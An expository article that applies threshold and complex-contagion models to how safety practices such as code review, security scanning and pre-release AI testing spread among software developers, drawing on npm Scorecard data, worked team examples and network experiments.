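# Threshold and complex-contagion models of how safety practices spread among developers

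## Safety practices, adoption and uneven spread

Threshold and complex-contagion models describe how a behaviour spreads when people respond to what others in their group already do. *The dynamics of two-stage contagion* (Katriel, 2018) lists smoking, rumours, political activism and the sale of new products among the many subjects that researchers have studied with models of social contagion. Software and AI developers are another natural case, because safety practices often become routine in one team but stay rare in another.

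A safety practice is a repeatable way of working that people follow to prevent harm from software or AI systems. Fixing a single security hole is useful, but it doesn't count as adopting a practice because it happens only once. One example of a practice is code review, in which a second developer reads a change before it enters the shared code. Another is security scanning, in which a program searches the code, or the outside components it relies on, for known weaknesses. A third is pre-release testing in AI development, in which a company probes a new model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before customers can use it.

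An adopter is a person or team that currently uses the practice. Exposure means contact with adopters. Sitting beside a colleague who scans every code change is exposure, but reading the company's policy on scanning is not.

Safety practices spread slowly because they are preventive, meaning that people adopt them now to avoid something unwanted later. Everett Rogers, author of the influential *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), called such practices preventive innovations. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, which deals with addiction, Rogers (2002) attributed their slow spread partly to the delay before any reward. The reward may also never be visible, since it is the absence of an accident. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar panels in Finland, also counts information-security behaviour as preventive, along with vaccines and wearable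 health devices.

The burdens, by contrast, are immediate. Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies with established security groups. They asked about tasks including reproducible builds, in which a company builds the same program more than once and compares the results bit by bit to confirm that nobody has inserted malicious code. The companies saw the value of this, but the time and computing resources it required deterred them, and none had fully implemented it. Developers also felt pressure to bring in outside components without waiting for them to be vetted.

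### How uneven the spread is

The clearest evidence of uneven adoption comes from npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download one another's packages. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) measured security practices there with OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation. Scorecard inspects a project's repository (the online store of its code and history), scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 checks, and calculates a weighted average.

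They started with 2,119,044 packages and kept those that had a GitHub repository, depended on at least one other package, and had at least one other package depending on them. Dropping repositories that held several packages left 172,999, and they obtained scores for 146,951 of these. The figures below show the share of repositories that scored above zero on each of the five practices most closely associated with security outcomes.

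| Practice | What the check looks for | Share scoring 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| License | The project declares a licence | 69% |
| Pinned Dependencies | The project fixes the exact versions of outside code it uses | 27.9% |
| Code Review | Somebody reviews changes before they enter the main code | 24% |
| Branch Protection | GitHub settings restrict what can enter the main code | 14% |
| Maintained | The project is at least 90 days old and shows recent activity | 13.3% |

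Roughly nine repositories in ten had an overall score of 3.6 or less, and none had a perfect one.

The table is generous because it counts any score from 1 to 10 as adoption. But only 13.3% of the repositories pass as maintained, so much of the sample is dormant code whose owners are no longer making decisions about security. Repositories with more contributors were also considerably more likely to practise code review (a rank correlation of 0.61, the strongest between any two predictors in the study), and a lone maintainer has nobody to do the reviewing. Some of the unevenness can therefore be explained without a theory of influence.

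Changes in the tool can also look like changes in behaviour. In *OpenSSF Scorecard*, Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier version of the tool on 832,422 npm packages, and 99.8% scored above zero for pinned dependencies. That version gave full marks to projects that had nothing for it to check, so the drop to 27.9% does not mean that developers abandoned the practice. The licence check did not have this flaw, and its figure hardly changed, from 68.6% in 2022 to 69% in the later study. Only 3.2% of npm packages in 2022 had a published security policy, a short file that tells users how to report a weakness.

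Adoption also differs between communities. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports Scorecard results for 5,937 entries in a catalogue of research software. Their median score was 2.9, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large non-profit that hosts open-source software. The gap seems to reflect fewer practices in use rather than a failure of the tool to read the repositories. We would expect such a gap if developers copy the people around them, but also if one community has common rules and the other does not.

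In the npm data, projects with higher overall scores had fewer known vulnerabilities. Yet when Zahan and Williams compared otherwise similar projects, those with stronger code review had more known vulnerabilities, which they interpret as better detection. If that is right, a team that adopts code review may at first see its count of known vulnerabilities rise, and colleagues who judge the practice by that count will be slow to adopt it.

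### Trying, continuing, and who counts as an adopter

Initial use is trying a practice for the first time, and sustained use is continuing with it. Some Scorecard checks measure the first and others the second. A project needs to add a licence file only once to keep scoring for it. The code-review check, as Zahan and colleagues describe it, first looks for a setting that requires a reviewer and otherwise examines the last 30 changes, so a project that reviewed code for a month in 2019 and then stopped gets no credit. The difference between one-off and repeated practices does not reliably predict which ones spread. Branch protection is largely a matter of settings, but only 14% of repositories have any of it.

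A second ambiguity concerns whose adoption is in question. A company can buy a scanner, announce it and report the practice as adopted while most of its engineers never open the tool. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running industry survey, records each activity at each organisation as simply present or absent. Williams and Migues used a finer scale:

- 0 if the company had not started;
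- 0.25 if one team was piloting the task;
- 0.5 if, say, the company had bought a tool and several engineers were using it;
- 0.75 if two teams had fully adopted it and others were following;
- 1 if all teams did it.

On that scale, the nine companies averaged 0.97 for automated scanning, 0.58 for security review of designs, 0.08 for signed commits (changes that carry cryptographic proof of who made them) and 0.03 for reproducible builds. Even among these firms, which had made supply-chain security a priority, adoption ranged from nearly universal to nearly absent.

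An average can hide how unevenly a practice has spread. A figure of 0.58 could describe nine companies that are all about halfway, or five where every team reviews its designs, one with a pilot and three with no reviews. The first case looks like slow progress and the second like a split between adopters and non-adopters. In contagion models, these are very different outcomes.

### The S-shaped curve and its limits

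The share of people who have adopted something often follows an S-shaped curve over time, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. Rogers made this curve famous. Contagion can explain the shape, because at first there are few adopters to learn from and at the end there are few people left to persuade. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the idea into an equation for sales of consumer durables, in which some people buy on their own initiative and others buy at a rate that rises with the number of existing owners.

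An S-shaped adoption curve can also appear when developers do not influence each other. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) explains that classical diffusion theory assumes bell-shaped adoption times. If each developer decides alone and their adoption dates follow a bell curve, the running total of adopters forms an S. With suitable scaling, this S stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve that simple contagion produces, a difference that few surveys of developers could detect.

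Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, report broad agreement that an S-shaped adoption curve is not a reliable sign of social learning in animals. Other processes can produce the curve, and real social learning can fail to produce it. Biologists had hoped the curve would reveal which tricks, such as opening milk bottles, birds and monkeys learn from one another. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, showed mathematically that contagion, social influence and social learning leave different patterns of acceleration, especially early on, even when people vary widely. Good data on total adoption could therefore make one mechanism more plausible than another, but Young does not regard this as identifying the mechanism or as a substitute for data on individuals. The npm study cannot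 provide even an adoption curve, because it records every repository at a single point in time.

### A baseline: one contact is enough

The simplest contagion model needs two assumptions. One contact with an adopter is enough to convert a person, and whenever somebody leaves the group, a newcomer who does not yet use the practice takes the empty place. Write A for the share of the group that currently uses the practice. Each adopter makes β effective contacts per unit of time, and a fraction 1 − A of these reach people who have not adopted. Staff leave at the turnover rate μ, so that 1/μ is the average length of stay. The share of adopters then changes at the rate

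A′ = βA(1 − A) − μA.

The first term represents conversions and the second represents departing adopters. Katriel's more general model reduces to this equation when everyone adopts at first contact. The equation's behaviour depends only on the contact parameter δ = β/μ, the average number of effective contacts an adopter makes before leaving.

Adoption stops changing when the two terms balance, which happens when A is zero or when β(1 − A) = μ, giving A = 1 − 1/δ. If δ is above 1, each early adopter recruits more than one new adopter on average before leaving, and adoption settles at 1 − 1/δ from any starting level above zero. If δ is 1 or less, the practice dies out.

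In a company where people stay four years on average, μ is 0.25 a year. If each adopter makes one effective contact every two years, β is 0.5 and δ is 2, and the practice settles at 50% of staff. At that level, 12.5% of staff adopt the practice each year and the same number of adopters leave. If each adopter instead makes five effective contacts in four years, δ is 5 and the practice settles at 80%. The contact rate affects speed even more than the final level. Starting from 1% of staff, the practice takes almost 16 years to get half-way to its plateau at the lower rate, and a little over four at the higher rate.

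The starting level of adoption affects only the timing. With δ at 2, a company ends with 50% of its staff using the practice whether it begins with 1% or 90%. As conditions improve, the settled level rises without a jump, from zero at δ = 1 to about 9% at 1.1 and 20% at 1.25. Epidemiologists use the same equation, called the SIS model, for infections that leave no immunity. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes the same threshold in that model, where an infection disappears if its reproduction number is below 1 and persists if it is above 1.

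In the model so far, people give up the practice only by leaving the company. Katriel also analyses a version in which adopters can abandon it and never return, so the difference between initial and sustained use begins to matter. Suppose the stay is still four years, people drop the practice after a year on average, and the contact rate is raised so that an adopter still makes five effective contacts before leaving or giving up. With adoption at first contact, 80% of staff will have tried the practice at some time, but only 16% will be using it. A survey of whether staff have ever used the practice would therefore produce very different results from one of whether they use it now.

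The classical one-stage models do not have two stable levels of adoption under identical conditions, as Katriel points out and *Oscillations in two-stage contagion on networks* (2026) repeats. In these models, two teams can settle at different levels only if something about them differs, such as how often colleagues work together or how long they stay.

Four views depart from this baseline. On the threshold view, one contact is usually not enough, because each developer adopts only after a certain number or share of others have. The complex-contagion view adds that the contacts must come from different people, so the pattern of ties between teams matters. On the two-stage view, a first contact usually just informs a person and a later one leads to adoption, while turnover keeps removing those who have got that far. On the organisational view, colleagues may matter less, and the difference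 between teams may lie in their rules, default settings and tools.

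## The threshold view: each developer waits for enough others

In the simple model of contagion, one effective contact with an adopter is enough for anyone to adopt. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), assumed instead that people differ in how many others must act before they will. He used riots as his main illustration, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no decision whose advantages or drawbacks depend on how many other people have already made it. His other examples include strikes, walking out of a boring lecture and the adoption of birth control in Korean villages.

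A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. A developer with a threshold of 0 will scan code even if nobody else does. One with a threshold of 6 will start once six colleagues have, and one who will never scan has a threshold higher than the number of colleagues on the team.

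### Why numbers might lower the cost

A rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A teacher without tenure risks more as one of three strikers than as one of three hundred. A safety practice could plausibly work the same way. The first developer on a team to run a security scanner has to set it up, learn alone which warnings to ignore, and explain why her changes take longer than everyone else's. The seventh can copy a working configuration, ask a colleague about a strange warning, and rely on a schedule that already allows for the delay. By then, developers who don't scan may have to explain why.

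*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with a safety practice of this kind. After a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, shaken by the injury, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not.

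But other people's precautions can make one's own less necessary. Schelling points out that parents who decline to vaccinate their children should care how much protection other families' vaccinations provide. A developer who knows that two careful colleagues will read every change may likewise read less carefully herself. Granovetter's model allows the net benefit of adopting to rise and fall as more people adopt, provided that it crosses zero only once. If it turns negative again, as it does for a diner who avoids both empty and packed restaurants, the number of adopters may never settle. The model therefore fits practices whose early adopters bear most of the set-up work and awkwardness better than those where one person's diligence replaces another's.

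### From thresholds to an outcome

Write r(t) for the share of the group that has adopted by period t, and F(x) for the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have adopted after two periods, then the adopters in the third period will be exactly those people whose thresholds are 60% or lower. In general,

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Adoption stops changing when F(r) = r. In this simple version, everyone responds to the whole group and not just to their own contacts.

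Granovetter's graphical method finds the stopping point without algebra. The curve F plots next period's adoption on the vertical axis against current adoption on the horizontal axis, and a 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. Starting at the current level, one moves vertically to the curve, then horizontally to the 45-degree line, and repeats. Adoption rises wherever the curve lies above the line and, if people are free to give up the practice, falls wherever it lies below.

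The curve can cross the line more than once, in which case the same group has more than one possible outcome. *Threshold Models* (2009), a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, works through a group of ten. One person has a threshold of 2, one of 3, two of 4, three of 5, one of 6 and one of 8, and the last will never take part. The crossings are at 0, 4 and 9. Suppose a manager persuades some of the group to try a practice, and they are free to stop. If three try it, only two people have thresholds that low, so the number of users falls to 2, then 1, then 0. If five try it, the number rises to 7, 8 and finally 9. The group stays at 4 only if it has exactly four users, since one more would move it to 9 and one fewer to 0.

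The middle crossing is the critical mass. Schelling reached the same idea differently. He assumed that everyone is alike and drew two curves, showing how the payoffs from adopting and from not adopting depend on how many others adopt. If adopting has the lower payoff when few adopt and the higher payoff when many do, the curves cross at the critical mass, and people can become stuck on the worse side of it while each waits for the others to switch. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Schelling, who looked for all the levels at which a group could settle, with Granovetter, who asked where a group would end up if it started with no adopters. A group that starts from zero stops at the first stable crossing and never reaches the higher ones, however attractive they are.

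### Small differences between groups

Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though only one of the 100 thresholds differs, and only by 1.

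The effect does not require thresholds that form a neat chain. Granovetter also tried a bell curve, with 100 people whose average threshold is 25. He kept that average fixed and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds differ. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

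On the graph, a wider spread lifts the lower part of the curve, because more people have very low thresholds. At the critical spread, the curve just touches the 45-degree line. Beyond that, the low crossing disappears and adoption continues until nearly everyone has joined. Solving the equation gives about 4 adopters in 100 at a standard deviation of 12, and practically all 100 at 12.5. As the spread grows further, however, the final number declines towards 50, because more and more people have thresholds that no crowd could meet.

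Because of this jump, two departments could give the same average answer when surveyed about how much support they would need before adopting threat modelling (a structured search for ways an attacker could abuse a system), but end up with very different adoption rates. Almost everyone in one department could adopt it, and almost no one in the other. Krueger and colleagues still present Granovetter's model as the individual-level basis for sudden changes in technology adoption and social norms.

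Chance alone can also produce such differences. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random from a very large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. Granovetter calculated that 37% of the crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0% and so would never start rioting. Another 14% would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half of all crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, even though they came from the same population as the crowds in which riots spread. A company that staffs its teams from a single pool of developers could get uneven adoption in the same way, even if the teams had the same management, training and tools.

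### A team of 20

The same arithmetic applies to a software team. Suppose 20 developers are deciding whether to scan their code, and their thresholds are as follows.

| Number of developers | Colleagues who must adopt first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 |

The first two developers start scanning on their own. Two adopters are enough for the next three to join, which makes five. The next group needs six adopters before it will start, so adoption stops at five, or 25% of the team.

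Now suppose somebody persuades one of those five waiting developers by other means, such as a good conference talk or an afternoon's help with the set-up. The team now has six adopters, so the other four in the group join. That makes ten, which is enough for everyone else to join, and adoption reaches 20. Persuading one developer has added 15 adopters, although the team's average threshold has fallen only from 6.8 to 6.5. Persuading one of the ten most reluctant developers would have worked just as well, because any sixth adopter would have been enough.

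Nineteen of the 20 developers are identical in both teams, but a visitor who compared the teams a year later would probably conclude, wrongly, that only one had a strong security culture. Low adoption also doesn't show that developers are unenthusiastic. If all 20 would happily scan as soon as one colleague did, but none would go first, nobody would scan.

High adoption can mislead too. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Developers might likewise fill in a risk form that they all privately consider useless.

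These calculations assume that people can see what their colleagues do. Schelling observed that a driver can easily find out how many cars have snow tyres, but not how many carry tow chains. Similarly, colleagues can see a scanner that posts its results on every code change more easily than one that runs privately on a developer's laptop. If adoption is hidden, enough people may already have adopted the practice to meet a colleague's threshold without the colleague knowing. Making existing use visible could then raise adoption without changing anyone's opinion of the practice.

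Critics often say the model is too extreme. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) objects that the model usually predicts that either nobody or everybody will act when thresholds follow a bell curve, as researchers often assume. That objection is fair for bell-shaped thresholds, but gaps between thresholds can stop adoption part-way, as in the team of 20.

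### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter took thresholds as given and did not try to explain them. A threshold model can therefore fit almost any history of adoption after the event, unless there is some independent way to say what the thresholds were. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, proposed a simple formula:

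threshold = R/γ.

Here R is a person's resistance, or how much better the status quo seems than the new product on its own merits, and γ is the weight the person gives to other people's choices. If R is 0.3 and γ is 0.6, the person adopts when half of their contacts have. An easier tool that halves the resistance also halves the threshold, to 25%. If R is negative, the person adopts regardless of what others do, and if R is larger than γ, the person doesn't adopt even when all of their contacts have.

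They estimated both quantities from online experiments in which about 300 people chose among messaging apps and another 300 or so chose among energy policies. The estimated thresholds were better than random ones at predicting choices the researchers had set aside, though this is a weak test. Other people's choices could make a difference in 61% of the pairings of a person with an app, but in only 20% of the pairings with an energy policy. Developers may be less open to influence than the app result suggests, because a security scanner, unlike a messaging app, is useful even if nobody else they know has it.

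Granovetter said his model would be uninteresting if nearly everyone in a group had a threshold of 0% or 100%, because their behaviour would not depend on how many others had acted. For example, people who open umbrellas when it starts to rain are mostly responding to the rain, not to each other. A company rule that blocks unscanned code could affect developers in the same way. But thresholds still matter under external pressure as long as some people wait for others. Somebody in a suit that must not get wet will open an umbrella sooner than the rest, and the model represents this as a lower threshold.

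Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured thresholds before any adoption had taken place. They offered 399 participants "products" that were really lotteries, each an urn of 40 balls. Drawing a blue ball paid 300 points and an orange one paid nothing, while declining the product paid a guaranteed 100. For each urn, participants stated whether they would adopt if zero, one, two, three or four of their four peers did, and their answers affected what they earned. In 92.9% of cases the answers fitted a threshold, meaning that a participant who would adopt with a given number of adopting peers would also adopt with more. The researchers acknowledge that asking the questions in order may have encouraged this consistency.

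When 90% of the balls were blue and all were visible, those willing to adopt needed an average of only 0.30 peers out of four. The figure rose to 1.83 when half the balls were blue, and to 1.59 when the urn was attractive but half of its balls were hidden. Safety practices often have modest benefits that are hard to see, so this evidence suggests that developers' thresholds will be fairly high. Generalizing from lotteries to work is a large step, however, because the participants faced no deadlines or disapproving colleagues and could not put off the decision.

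The experiment also shows why adoption is hard to forecast. The features of the urns and the participants' measured traits together explained 34.9% of the variation in thresholds. Even a small error in estimating thresholds can ruin a forecast, because in Granovetter's crowd, changing one person's threshold can reduce the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

### Reading thresholds from past adoption

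Most researchers have had to infer thresholds from records of who adopted when. Granovetter suggested estimating a person's threshold as the number of people who adopted before them. He admitted that this is circular as an explanation, but it could show which kinds of people have low thresholds, and those patterns might then predict what happens elsewhere.

David Dozier tested the threshold model in 1977 with the birth-control records of 23 Korean villages, as Granovetter reports. He used 18 villages to relate women's thresholds to their characteristics, and then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained a little more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were almost exactly right. This was not a true forecast, because some of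 the characteristics could only have been measured after the women had decided.

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* describes a later measure, introduced by Thomas Valente in 1996, that counts only the share of a person's own contacts who had adopted by the time that person did. This measure can overstate how many adopters a person needs. Suppose that in the team of 20, the ten most reluctant developers all need ten adopters and start scanning one after another. The first starts when ten colleagues are scanning and the last when 19 are. Anyone reading the logs would conclude that the last developer needed 19 colleagues, although he needed only ten and may have started late because he was on holiday.

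Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, showed how often records of adoption fail to reveal people's thresholds. They simulated networks of 1,000 people whose true thresholds they knew. With an average of 12 contacts each, about 721 people adopted, but the records revealed the exact thresholds of only 113. With 20 contacts each, they revealed 13 out of 983. The researchers also followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users and found that about a fifth of first uses had uncertain thresholds. For two hashtags in five, changing how they handled this uncertainty reversed the conclusion about whether seeing more users encouraged people to join in.

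The usual method therefore makes people look more dependent on their colleagues than they are. A better method would also record what each developer could see on days they did not adopt the practice, since that sets a lower limit on their threshold. Version-control systems, which keep a dated history of every change to the code, might make this possible for visible practices. The theory does better in the laboratory. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a threshold model that correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of experimental societies.

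### What happens when people are less predictable

In Granovetter's model, people act at exactly their thresholds and will wait forever if nobody else moves. Real developers sometimes try a tool out of boredom, or forget to run it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict rule with a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))).

T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of adoption, both as percentages of the group. The parameter m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, the value used most often, a person has a 50% chance of acting when adoption is exactly at the threshold, about 12% when it is ten points short, and less than 1% when it is 25 points short. People can also stop after adopting.

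Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in people's decisions made group outcomes more predictable. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread. When everyone followed the threshold rule strictly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached it within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and filled the gap that had been holding the others back. Random lapses did not ruin cascades that would otherwise have succeeded.

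This weakens Granovetter's claim that tiny differences decide the outcome, at least for large groups. In groups of ten, randomness reduced the variation in outcomes much less. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation was still 21 percentage points, compared with 27 under the strict rule. A small group is more likely to have wide gaps between its members' thresholds and has fewer people who might happen to fill them. Many software teams are closer in size to ten than to 100.

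For the team of 20, the size of the gap matters more than whether there is one. With five adopters, the team is one adopter, or five percentage points, short of the next threshold. By Macy and Evtushenko's formula, each of the five waiting developers then has a 27% chance of adopting in the next round, and the chance that at least one does is 79%, so the team would probably not stay at five for long. If those five developers needed ten adopters instead of six, the chance of any new adopter in a given round would be about 10%, and a single recruit would still leave the team four short. Macy and Evtushenko chose the amount of randomness in their simulations rather than estimating it from behaviour, so how long a real team would stay stuck depends on how often its developers try something that hardly any of their colleagues do.

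## The complex-contagion view: several colleagues must adopt first

In Granovetter's equation, each developer responds to adoption across the whole group. In most companies, though, developers see the work of only some of their colleagues, so the outcome may depend on who works with whom. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) put thresholds into networks where people respond only to their own contacts. They called a contagion simple if contact with one adopter can be enough for a person to adopt, and complex if the person needs contact with two or more different adopters.

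Centola and Macy were arguing against another of Granovetter's ideas. In 1973 he had claimed that acquaintances spread "whatever is to be diffused" further than close friends do, because friends mostly know the same people while acquaintances connect distant parts of society. They accepted this for diseases and news of job openings, but not for behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial. A developer can easily learn from an acquaintance in another office that a scanner exists, but she may want to hear from more than one person before she puts up with slower builds and a long list of warnings.

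### One persistent colleague or two different ones

Needing several exposures is different from needing several adopters. If each mention of a practice has a probability P of persuading someone, the chance that the person has adopted after E mentions is

1 − (1 − P)^E.

In simple contagion, if each mention of a practice independently has a 10% chance of leading a developer to adopt it, ten mentions give a 65% chance of adoption, even if they all come from the same colleague. In complex contagion with a threshold of two, repeated mentions from one colleague add nothing, and the developer adopts only after a second colleague has.

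Centola and Macy give four reasons why a second or third adopter might matter. One is that the benefits may be complementary, so the practice is more useful to each person when others use it too. Signed commits are an example from software. A company can safely reject every unsigned change only when all its developers sign theirs, so the first person to sign gains little.

Credibility is another reason developers may wait for several colleagues to adopt a practice. Centola and Macy cite a 1966 study in which doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. One developer may praise a new scanner only because their own code is unusually tidy, so a second recommendation, from someone who works on a different product, is harder to dismiss.

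A practice may also need legitimacy. An engineer who delays an AI model's release to finish testing it may look obstructive if nobody else has done so, but careful if three colleagues have.

The last reason is emotional contagion, in which people in a crowd excite one another. The nearest equivalent in software may be the week after a serious breach, when developers see their colleagues' alarm and start checking their own code. This is probably the least important of the four reasons for safety practices, because they have to continue after the alarm fades.

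The reasons need different remedies. Good published evidence about a scanner might replace the second recommendation, but evidence cannot make signing commits useful to the only person who does it.

The reason people need several adopters also affects whether the threshold is a number or a share of contacts. In *Complex contagions*, a later handbook chapter, Centola points out that non-adopters also exert influence, because their inaction suggests that the practice is not widely accepted. If credibility is the obstacle, two recommendations may be enough, however many colleagues have never mentioned the tool. If the obstacle is legitimacy or coordination, people typically need a significant fraction of their contacts to adopt. If that fraction is half, a developer with four close colleagues needs two adopters, and a senior engineer who works with 40 people needs 20. Centola concludes that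 unfamiliar behaviours usually take hold among moderately connected people and reach the best-connected ones late. A company's best-known engineer may therefore be the hardest person to recruit first.

### Two teams of ten

Suppose all ten developers in team A scan their code and none of the ten in team B do. Everyone works with all their teammates and adopts scanning once two of their contacts have. The table shows what happens with different ties between the teams, where a1 and a2 are in team A and b1 and b2 are in team B.

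| Ties between the teams | What team B sees | Adopters in team B |
|---|---|---|
| a1 with b1 | b1 sees one adopter | 0 |
| a1, a2 and a3 with b1 | b1 sees three adopters, but the others see only b1 | 1 |
| a1 with all ten members of B | Everyone sees one adopter | 0 |
| a1 with b1, a2 with b1, a2 with b2 | b1 sees two adopters, then b2 does, then everyone does | 10 |

In the last row, b1 adopts after seeing a1 and a2. Now b2 can see a2 and b1, so b2 adopts as well. The other eight members of team B work with both b1 and b2, so they adopt too.

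Centola and Macy call the number of ties that connect two groups the width of the bridge between them. If people need a adopting contacts, the narrowest bridge that can carry the practice has

a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2

ties. The first person to adopt needs a ties to the other group, the second needs one fewer because the first now counts, and so on. Two required contacts make the minimum width three, three make it six, and four make it ten. The ties must also be in the right places, since ten ties from a1 carry nothing in the example while three well-placed ones carry the practice to the whole team.

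Companies often connect teams through code review. In the example, if a1 reviews every change that team B makes, all ten developers there see only one person who scans, however many reviews a1 does. If a1 and a2 share the reviewing so that each developer deals with both, they all see two adopters straight away. Under these assumptions, a second shared reviewer does far more to spread scanning than extra hours from the first. This works only if the reviews show team B that the reviewers themselves scan.

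A bridge can also carry a practice in only one direction. The three ties in the last row of the table would carry a practice from team B to team A as well as from A to B. But suppose that b2 works with a3 instead of a2. Scanning still spreads from A to B, because b1 sees a1 and a2, and b2 then sees a3 and b1. But if only team B had adopted threat modelling, a1, a2 and a3 would each see one adopter, and nobody in team A would follow.

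Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found that such one-way routes are the norm in complex contagion. They simulated contagions on artificial networks, on friendships in 86 American schools and on ties between households in 43 Indian villages. The flow became more lopsided as people needed more adopters around them, and it was most lopsided across ties between distant parts of a network. The pattern held even when people sometimes adopted below their thresholds. In the two-team example, three ties placed at random among the 100 possible pairs would carry a practice from A to B about 25% of the time, but in both directions only 5% of the time. Team B could therefore adopt most of team A's practices while A adopts none of B's, even if the two are equally open-minded.

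### How long ties can block a practice

To study larger networks, Centola and Macy started with people in a ring, each tied to the two nearest people on each side. Suppose the people are numbered in order around the ring, and 1 and 2 have adopted a practice. It spreads outwards from them if one contact is enough. It also spreads if two are needed, because 3 adopts after contact with 1 and 2, then 4 adopts after contact with 2 and 3, and so on.

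Replacing one local tie with a long tie to someone on the far side of the network speeds up the spread considerably when one adopting contact is enough to persuade someone, because the distant person adopts and the practice starts spreading from there as well. When two are needed, the distant person does not adopt, because the long tie connects them to only one adopter.

The missing local tie can block the spread in one direction. If it connected 20 with 21, then 21 sees only one adopter (19) when the practice arrives, and 22 also sees only one (20). Neither adopts, so the practice has to reach them from the other side of the ring. A second break on that side would cut off everyone between the two breaks.

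The ring is fragile because each person has so few contacts. If everyone has z contacts, the bridge between neighbouring groups has at most z(z + 2)/8 ties. With four contacts, the bridge has at most three ties, the minimum for a threshold of two, so none can be spared. With ten contacts, it can have 15 ties, of which 12 are spare. Some of the spare ties can be replaced with long ones without breaking the chain, and a complex contagion then spreads faster too.

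In computer simulations on a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, people adopted a behavior only after enough of their contacts had. When they needed two contacts to adopt first, replacing a few ties with random ones made no difference, replacing more sped up the spread, and replacing more than about 10% stopped it almost entirely. When they needed three, the limit was about 3%. Every run reached either at least 99% of the population or less than 1%. For a simple contagion, more random ties always helped.

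Centola and Macy found much the same when they varied people's thresholds and influence. Networks in which a few people had over 100 contacts and most had fewer than five were even more fragile. In these networks, a contagion that required two adopters almost always failed once more than 0.1% of ties were random.

A company reorganisation resembles this rewiring. If it splits up established teams to connect people across the company, news of a new practice should travel faster, but fewer developers may have two close colleagues who use it. Adding cross-team contacts while keeping teams together is safer, at least if the threshold is a number of adopters. If it is a share of contacts, new contacts who do not use the practice can hold a developer back. For someone with two adopters among four colleagues, four new non-adopting contacts would reduce the share from 50% to 25%.

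### Centola's online experiment

In 2007, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. The closest was a study of the blogging site LiveJournal, which found that people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with one another. This is only weak evidence of influence, since a circle of friends may share an interest in the community's topic.

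In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) dealt with this problem by building the networks himself. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He then studied whether they registered for an online forum that rated health resources and that only participants could see or join. Whenever a participant registered, each of her buddies received an email inviting them to do the same.

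Centola randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies tended to be buddies with one another. In the random networks, people had the same number of buddies, but few of those buddies were connected to one another. He ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network, and started each one with a single adopter. After three weeks, an average of 53.77% had registered in the clustered networks, compared with 38.26% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

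A second email made people significantly more likely to register than one alone, and a third had a smaller effect. Further emails had no significant effect, although few people received that many. Because Centola assigned people to networks at random, the difference between clustered and random networks is good evidence that network structure affected registration.

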